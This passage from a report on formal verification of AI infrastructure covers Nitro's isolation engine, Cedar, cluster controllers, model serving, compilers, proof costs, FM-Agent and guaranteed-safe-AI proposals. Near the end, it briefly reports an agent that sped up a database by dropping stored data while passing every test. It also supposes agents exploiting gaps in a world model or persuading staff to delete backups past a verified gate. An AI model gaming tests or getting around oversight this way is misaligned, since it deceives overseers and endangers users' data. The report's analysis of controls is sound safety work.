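| Compilers and GPU code | Hundreds of thousands to millions | Often weekly | Clear except for rounding | CompCert, for ordinary processors | Rounding, undocumented hardware |

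### Isolating customers: Amazon's Nitro

Cloud companies let customers share a physical computer by giving each one a virtual machine, and a program called a hypervisor keeps these machines apart. Amazon announced a verified component for this job in December 2025 and made it generally available in June 2026, on servers with its Graviton5 processor.

The existing hypervisor also contained device drivers and business logic, which made it too complex to verify. Engineers therefore moved the code that enforces isolation into a small separate program, the isolation engine, written in a restricted form of Rust (Amazon Science, *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*). The hypervisor still controls which virtual machines start and how much memory each one gets, but it can no longer access customers' data directly. It must go through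 the isolation engine, which checks every request. Li, Li and colleagues had earlier divided Linux's hypervisor in a similar way in *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor* (2021), so that a proof about a small core was enough to establish security properties of the whole.

The Isabelle proofs cover functional correctness, confidentiality and integrity. Confidentiality here means that if two states of the system look the same to an observer and differ only in someone else's private data, they must still look the same after any step. A program that sets a public register to 1 whenever a private register holds 1 violates this requirement, because the observer can then tell the two states apart.

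As with seL4, the theorem doesn't rule out timing attacks like Spectre if the model has no clock or cache.

In *Nitro Isolation Engine*, Mulligan (2025) announced that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations". Later descriptions are narrower. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi limits the claim to the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and lists the Rust compiler and the hardware among the components that users must still trust. A conference abstract by Chong, Dockins and colleagues lists management of PCI devices and virtual interrupt controllers as future work. AI accelerators usually connect to a computer as PCI devices, so the current proof is more useful for isolating agents that run ordinary code than for isolating customers who rent accelerators.

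Amazon's model and proofs grew from about 260,000 lines in December 2025 to 330,000 in June 2026. At the seL4 team's rate of roughly 10,000 lines per person-year, that many lines would take 33 person-years, or about $5 to $8 million at the labour rates in the seL4 records. Amazon's engineers had better tools, so they may have needed less time. They proved the locks and other concurrency code separately, in Iris and Verus, so someone has to make sure that the main proof's assumptions match exactly what those proofs establish.

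Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs. Outsiders could then look for the kind of gap between claims and checked proofs that Kobeissi found in libcrux.

### Guarding weights and granting access: Cedar

A company can encrypt a model's weights with verified routines, and the $467 proof of curve25519-dalek suggests that such routines are now among the cheapest things to verify. But encryption doesn't stop someone with a valid key from reading the weights, so their security also depends heavily on the software that controls who may use the key.

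Cedar is an open-source example of such software. When a person tries to perform an action in an application, Cedar's engine checks the request against rules that the application's developers have written. It allows the request only if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does.

Amazon did not prove the production code correct. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe a cheaper method, in which they wrote a short model of Cedar in Lean, proved theorems about it, and then tested the production code against it:

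| Part | Lines |
|---|---|
| Lean model | 1,673 |
| Lean proofs | 5,714 |
| Production code in Rust | 15,693 |

Every day, a fuzzer spends six hours on each set of tests, generating millions of inputs for most of them. Some tests run the Lean model and the Rust program on the same request and rules and compare the answers. Others check the Rust code directly, for example by printing a rule, reading it back in and comparing the two versions. By 2024 the proofs had exposed four bugs and the tests another 21. Ten of the 21 were found by comparing the program with the model, and eight were in the code that reads and formats rules, which has no model.

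The model and proofs would take about nine person-months at 10,000 lines a year. Proving the Rust code itself at seL4's rate would take almost 20 person-years. With the first method, the Rust program could still differ from the model on an untested input, but programmers can write ordinary Rust and change it freely.

A more likely failure is a wrong rule. Suppose a lab lets its researchers download model weights and adds a rule that forbids this whenever `resource.restricted` is true, but someone misspells the attribute as `resource.restrictd`. Evaluating the rule now causes an error, and Cedar ignores any rule that causes one. The rule that permits downloads still applies, so researchers can download restricted weights even though every theorem about Cedar remains true. Cedar's validator would catch this misspelling if the developers ran it, but it can't catch a correctly spelled rule that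 gives the wrong people access.

Cedar's design also lets a solver compare two sets of rules and find a request that one allows and the other denies. A lab could run this comparison before each change to see whether the new rules give anyone more access. Someone would still have to decide whether that access is appropriate.

### Cluster controllers

AI companies run their models on clusters of thousands of machines, often using the cluster manager Kubernetes. Programs called controllers do much of the cluster management by comparing the state a user has asked for with the actual state and trying to remove the difference. If a user wants five copies of a model server and three are running, the controller has to start two more. If it crashes after starting one, it must start exactly one more when it restarts.

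Anvil lets developers write such controllers in Rust and verify them with Verus. The main property they verify is that if the user's request stops changing, the controller eventually brings the cluster to the requested state and keeps it there. Ding and colleagues cite about 2.5 person-months to write and verify one controller, with a proof-to-code ratio between 4.5 and 7.4. At the seL4 labour rates, that much work costs roughly $29,000 to $51,000 per controller, so a company could afford to verify its most important ones without help from AI.

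But "eventually" sets no deadline, so a controller that takes a year to start a server still satisfies the theorem. The proof also relies on a model of Kubernetes, and nobody has verified the code of Kubernetes itself. Some of a cluster manager's tasks also have no agreed specification. When two research teams want the same thousand GPUs, for example, the company has to define a fair division before anyone can prove that the scheduler makes one.

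### Model serving

A model server processes requests from many customers at once. To avoid repeating work, it keeps each conversation's intermediate results in the accelerator's memory, usually in blocks that it reuses when the conversation ends. If the table that records who owns each block is wrong, one customer's answer may draw on another customer's text.

The rule against this is easy to state. Each block in use must belong to one customer, and a request may read only its sender's blocks. A proof would need an invariant about the table and a lemma for each operation that changes the table, much like seL4's proofs about memory.

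Many servers would violate a stronger rule, that other customers' requests never affect an answer. They combine requests into batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the accelerator adds numbers. The order can affect rounding, and a tiny rounding difference occasionally changes the next word. Some servers also share stored results between customers whose requests begin with the same text. This saves money, but a customer who gets an unusually fast answer can infer that someone else recently sent that text.

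To verify a complete server, someone would therefore have to decide which of these effects are acceptable. It is more practical to verify the ownership table and test the rest.

### Compilers and GPU code

A machine-learning compiler turns a description of a network into programs for an accelerator, rearranging the calculation to make it faster. For example, it may replace (AB)ᵀ, the transpose of a product of two matrices, with BᵀAᵀ. These replacement rules suit formal proof because each is short and has a clear meaning. The 2025 TensorRight paper reports that its automatic tool proved about two-thirds of 175 rules taken from XLA, Google's compiler, for tensors of any size.

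Rounding makes the specification less clear. The order of additions doesn't matter with exact numbers, but it can with rounded ones. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format can't represent 100,000,001, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. If the specification forbade the compiler from ever changing a rounded result, the compiler would have to give up many useful optimisations. The specification could allow some error instead, but then someone has to choose a limit and prove that the combined error of thousands of operations stays within it.

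GPU programs add the problem of concurrency, since thousands of threads run at the same time. Tools such as GPUVerify (2012) can prove that these threads don't interfere harmfully with each other's data. Such proofs largely don't cover the translation to machine code. NVIDIA documents an intermediate language called PTX, but a closed-source compiler turns PTX into the instructions that its chips execute. CompCert doesn't help, because it generates code only for ordinary processors.

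Of the six components, compilers and GPU code are therefore the furthest from a complete proof, but individual compiler rules and small GPU programs are realistic targets, especially those that many models use.

### The price of code beside the price of proof

AI has cut the cost of writing code so much that proof still looks expensive, even though it has become cheaper too. In 2026 GitHub moved the software that runs its Copilot coding agent from TypeScript to Rust. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, describes the result as 800,000 lines of production code. Agents wrote most of it in about 14.5 weeks. According to Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, Toub estimated that the project took about $120,000 in model fees and three weeks of his own time, when it would once have taken a team a year or two.

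The model fees came to 15 cents per line, but the full cost was higher because Toub's colleagues wrote connections to other languages and reviewed the work. A rewrite is easier than a new program because the old program shows what the new one should do. But Engineer's Codex warns that agents tend to miss behaviour hidden in the old code. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, points out that no human read all 800,000 lines, so GitHub relied on tests and selective review to find mistakes.

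There are two ways to estimate what AI proofs would cost per line of such code. One starts from the price of a line of proof. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has more than 13 million lines of Lean, and The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calculates that the text the model wrote would have cost $300,000 at the price of a comparable public model, or about 2.3 cents per line of proof. If a program needs 23 lines of proof per line of code, as seL4 did, the proof costs 53 cents per line of code. If it needs 1,500, as the machine-code proofs in OSS-Verify may, the proof costs about $35 per line of code.

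The other estimate starts from the number of proof goals. The seL4 verification has about 70,000 goals for 8,700 lines of C, or about eight per line. At $3.90 per goal, the average for the AoA agent, this comes to about $31 per line.

Proof therefore costs between 3 and 230 times as much as code in model fees alone. The range is wide because neither method of estimating it is very reliable. One relies on Fermat's Last Theorem, which is mathematics rather than software, and the other on the seL4 goals, which may include later proofs about security and other processors. When people did all the work on seL4, the two refinement proofs cost about five times as much as the kernel. Proof may well have become more expensive relative to code since then, even though the price of both has fallen.

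### A 50,000-line isolation layer

The first estimate is for a system like Nitro's isolation engine or a large microkernel, with 50,000 lines of which 5% change each year. It uses these assumptions:

- A specialist costs $250,000 a year.
- By hand, the specification and first proof take as much work per line as they did for seL4 (0.5 and 11 person-years for 8,700 lines).
- With agents, each line of code requires eight goals at $3.90, and experts spend a tenth of the time that a proof by hand would take on supervision.
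- In the last column, agents cost $0.41 per goal, the lowest price in the experiments, and need no supervision.
- Someone other than the author reviews the specification, which takes as long as writing it.
- Re-proving changed code costs 93% as much as first proving the same amount of code, as in the mixture of changes used for the 10,000-line system.
- The specification changes as fast as the code.

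| Cost | By hand | With agents | With cheaper, unsupervised agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | $0.7 million | $0.7 million | $0.7 million |
| First proof | $15.8 million | $3.1 million | $0.2 million |
| Review | $0.7 million | $0.7 million | $0.7 million |
| Total for the first version | $17.2 million | $4.6 million | $1.6 million |
| Each later year | $0.8 million | $0.2 million | $0.1 million |

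When people write the first proof by hand, it makes up more than 90% of the cost of the first version. When agents write it, it still makes up about two-thirds, and half of the proof's cost is supervision. If agents no longer needed supervision, the proof would cost less than specification and review once the price per goal fell below about $3.60, and AoA's price is already close to that.

The 10% for supervision is a guess. The expert who directed the port of CompCert to Lean spent about 4% of the time the original took, but the agents in that project had an existing proof to follow. A new isolation layer needs new invariants, and if agents can't find them, the cost will be much closer to that of a proof by hand.

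The estimate also assumes that effort grows in proportion to size. If it grew with the square of the size, as some of the seL4 group's research suggests, the proof by hand would take 363 person-years instead of 63. Dividing the layer into independent parts would reduce that risk.

Even so, a few million dollars is a modest price for software that protects every customer of a large cloud company. It matters as much that the software rarely changes as that its specification is clear, because the company can keep using the proof for years at little extra cost.

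### A million-line serving stack

The second estimate is for a million lines of serving software, of which 2%, or 20,000 lines, change each week. Over a year, the changes add up to about the size of the whole program. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a product that changed faster, growing from nothing to about a million lines in five months, or roughly 45,000 lines a week, with three engineers directing the agents that wrote it.

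With the same assumptions as before, keeping this stack verified would cost the following amounts each year:

| Cost per year | By hand | With agents | With cheaper, unsupervised agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | $14 million | $14 million | $14 million |
| Re-proof | $292 million | $58 million | $3 million |
| Review | $14 million | $14 million | $14 million |
| Total | $321 million | $87 million | $32 million |

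Re-proof is the largest cost unless agents become both cheap and able to work unsupervised. It would take about 1,170 specialists by hand, and about 117 even with supervised agents. Writing the new code, at 15 cents per line, would cost $150,000 a year in model fees, less than 0.2% of the $87 million.

Speed is a smaller problem than cost. If 20,000 lines change each week and require proofs of 160,000 goals, the work would take 594 days of model time at 321 seconds per goal, the average for the Iris lemmas. About 85 agents in parallel could finish it within the week.

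The amounts for specification and review are the least certain. Many changes to a serving stack only make it faster without changing the specification, as in the experiment with CompCert. But a serving stack has no settled specification, and writing one could take much more effort per line than it did for seL4. A person who has to approve specification changes every week may also become careless, and the estimate doesn't include the cost of the resulting mistakes.

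A company can avoid most of this expense by verifying only a core, as Amazon did with Nitro. Suppose 50,000 of the million lines determine which customer's data each request can reach, and 20% of these lines change each year. With supervised agents, the first version would cost $4.6 million and each later year about $0.9 million, or 1% of the cost for the whole stack. Bugs in the other 950,000 lines could still crash the server or produce wrong answers, but if the core really controls all access to customers' data, those bugs couldn't leak it by letting one customer's request read another customer's memory.

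Separating such a core may require redesigning the stack, but at GitHub's prices this is a much weaker objection than it would have been a few years ago.

### FM-Agent: reasoning without a checked proof

For the code outside a verified core, there are cheaper methods that find bugs without proving their absence. FM-Agent, from April 2026, has a language model imitate the way an automated verifier works. It processes a program in three steps:

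1. It writes a specification for each function in ordinary English, starting with the functions that run first. It works out what a function should do mainly from the code that calls it.
2. It goes through the function's code block by block, stating what must be true after each block. If the final statement doesn't meet the specification, it records a possible bug.
3. It tries up to ten times to write an input for the whole program that triggers the bug, and reports only the bugs it can trigger.

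The order of work in the first step matters because a specification derived from faulty code may repeat the fault. Ding and colleagues give an example from a C compiler that Claude wrote. One function checks whether a word is a C keyword, and to save time it immediately rejects any word that doesn't begin with one of 16 letters. The list omits n, so the compiler doesn't recognise `nullptr`. A model that looked only at this function concluded that it was correct to reject every word beginning with an unlisted letter. A model that looked at the callers wrote that the function must accept every C keyword, which exposed the bug.

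FM-Agent examined four programs written by AI, with 277,000 lines in total, and confirmed 522 new bugs in about two days:

| Program | Lines | Bugs |
|---|---|---|
| C compiler by Anthropic | 143,000 | 339 |
| VibeTensor, a deep-learning framework by NVIDIA | 108,000 | 141 |
| VibeOS, an operating system | 15,000 | 23 |
| Bespoke OLAP, a database engine | 11,000 | 19 |

VibeTensor is the closest of these to AI infrastructure. Its developers had already run more than 400 tests, compared its results with PyTorch's, and had several agents review the code. FM-Agent still found 50 bugs that silently gave wrong results, such as incorrect values in a tensor.

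The FM-Agent run used 3.4 billion tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) of Claude Sonnet 4.6. At list prices of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, this would cost between $10,000 and $51,000, or 4 to 18 cents per line. That is close to what GitHub paid to write its code. FM-Agent can limit later runs to the functions that a change is likely to affect, which makes it practical for software that changes every week.

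To test whether the method helped, Ding and colleagues ran a simpler version on the C compiler. It wrote specifications from the code alone and asked the model directly whether the code met them. It found 57 bugs, compared with 339 for the full method. Because the experiment changed both steps, it doesn't show which one mattered more. The simpler version may also have used far fewer tokens, which could explain part of the gap.

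A clean result from FM-Agent does not prove that the code is correct. In a preliminary test, the model correctly predicted the output of small functions in 438 of 444 cases (98.6%). If it were equally reliable on each block of a 20-block function, and its errors were independent, it would get every block right only about 75% of the time. Ding and colleagues don't know how many bugs FM-Agent missed. FM-Agent also handles only sequential code, and much of a serving stack is concurrent.

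FM-Agent is therefore a cheap way to improve software that is too large or changes too fast to verify. It can't replace the proof of an isolation layer, because an attacker needs only one bug it missed.

### De Moura's verified stack

Leo de Moura, Lean's creator, argues for verifying a whole stack of software on which other programs can build, not just a few cores. *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026) is an interview with him about this plan and about verifying the sandboxes and security policies that restrict AI agents. De Moura works for Amazon, which sells services that rely on this kind of verification.

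The argument in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) is partly about speed. Agents can try risky optimisations if a proof checker rejects any change that breaks the program's guarantee. Its example is lean-zip, which agents improved until it compressed 212 MB of test files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a library written in Rust. Other libraries were still faster, and lean-zip used more memory.

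The need to repair proofs by hand used to discourage changes to verified software. The CompCert experiment suggests that agents can now do much of that work when the specification stays the same. Lorica also describes an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the modified database passed every test. A proof would have prevented this only if the specification had required the database to keep users' data.

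Past failures also support verifying more layers. Most of the bugs in the three verified distributed systems, and in libcrux and hpke-rs, were in unproved code. The buffer overflow that kirancodes found was in Lean's runtime, which would run beneath every program in a Lean-based stack. A verified runtime would remove that kind of bug. De Moura's plan addresses the places where verified software has most often failed, but each new layer needs its own specification, and each layer's guarantee has to match the next layer's assumptions.

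Cost is the main difficulty. Verification makes most sense for components that many programs share and that rarely change, such as compression, cryptography and compilers, because millions of users benefit from one proof. A company's own serving code changes much faster, and the cost of verifying it is spread over far fewer users. Anthropic argues that AI now finds and exploits bugs so easily that standard defences no longer suffice, which makes proofs about the shared components worth more.

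### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed proving claims about the effects of AI systems, as well as about the software around them. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model. They also allow weaker guarantees, such as an upper bound on the probability of harm.

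Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the paper, have since pursued different parts of this programme. Dalrymple led Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the British research agency ARIA. Bengio founded LawZero in 2025 to develop an AI that estimates how likely an action is to cause harm, which gives a probability instead of a proof. Tegmark supervised an MIT master's thesis by Yao (2026), *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, on getting language models to write verified code. The thesis is useful for infrastructure but doesn't address the world model.

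The world model is the hardest part. seL4's proof needs only a model of a processor, which engineers designed and documented. Even that model left out the speculative reads behind Spectre, and its assumption about cache management was false on some Arm configurations. There is no comparable documentation of how a patient reacts to a drug or how a crowd reacts to a rumour. A model of these reactions would contain many more mistakes, and a capable AI system might find actions that cause harm through something the model leaves out.

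The approach is more promising when an AI system can act only through a narrow interface. Suppose an agent manages a company's backups, and every request it makes goes through a verified gate. The world model is the storage service's list of copies, and the specification is that the agent may delete a copy only if two others exist. The proof is about the gate, so it holds no matter what the neural network does, provided the list is accurate and the agent has no other way to delete data. This is ordinary infrastructure verification, and it could prevent some serious accidents, but it doesn't help if the agent persuades an employee to delete the backups.

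### Specifications and physical assumptions as the limit

Critics of both programmes argue that there are deeper problems than writing proofs. Tolmach and Klaus hold that as proofs take less work to produce, specifications, models and the choice of assumptions become the bottleneck. Murray and van Oorschot objected earlier that a proof is about a formal model, never the deployed system itself, and this objection applies however little work the proof takes.

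The record of failures largely supports them. The KRACK attack broke a protocol despite its sound proof, because the proof's model left out key installation. People who searched CompCert, seL4 and the three distributed systems found no proved code that violated its specification. They did find wrong specifications, false assumptions and faulty unproved code, so better provers would not have prevented most of these failures.

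The cost record fits their argument less well, at least until recently. Specifications were a small part of the work on seL4, and the difficulty of the proof kept most companies from trying verification. Specification and review become the larger cost only in the estimates where agents are cheap and need no supervision.

Some physical assumptions also limit a proof more than others. Testing a chip can show whether a cache instruction works as its manual describes, and an engineer can fix a processor description if it is wrong. Tolmach and Klaus themselves see value in formal models even before a proof is complete, because programmers can test real code against them, as Amazon does with Cedar. For an isolation layer, the critics' objections are reasons to test the assumptions and publish them. The objections weaken a claim that an AI system is safe in the world much more, because nobody can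 list all the assumptions behind that claim, let alone test them.
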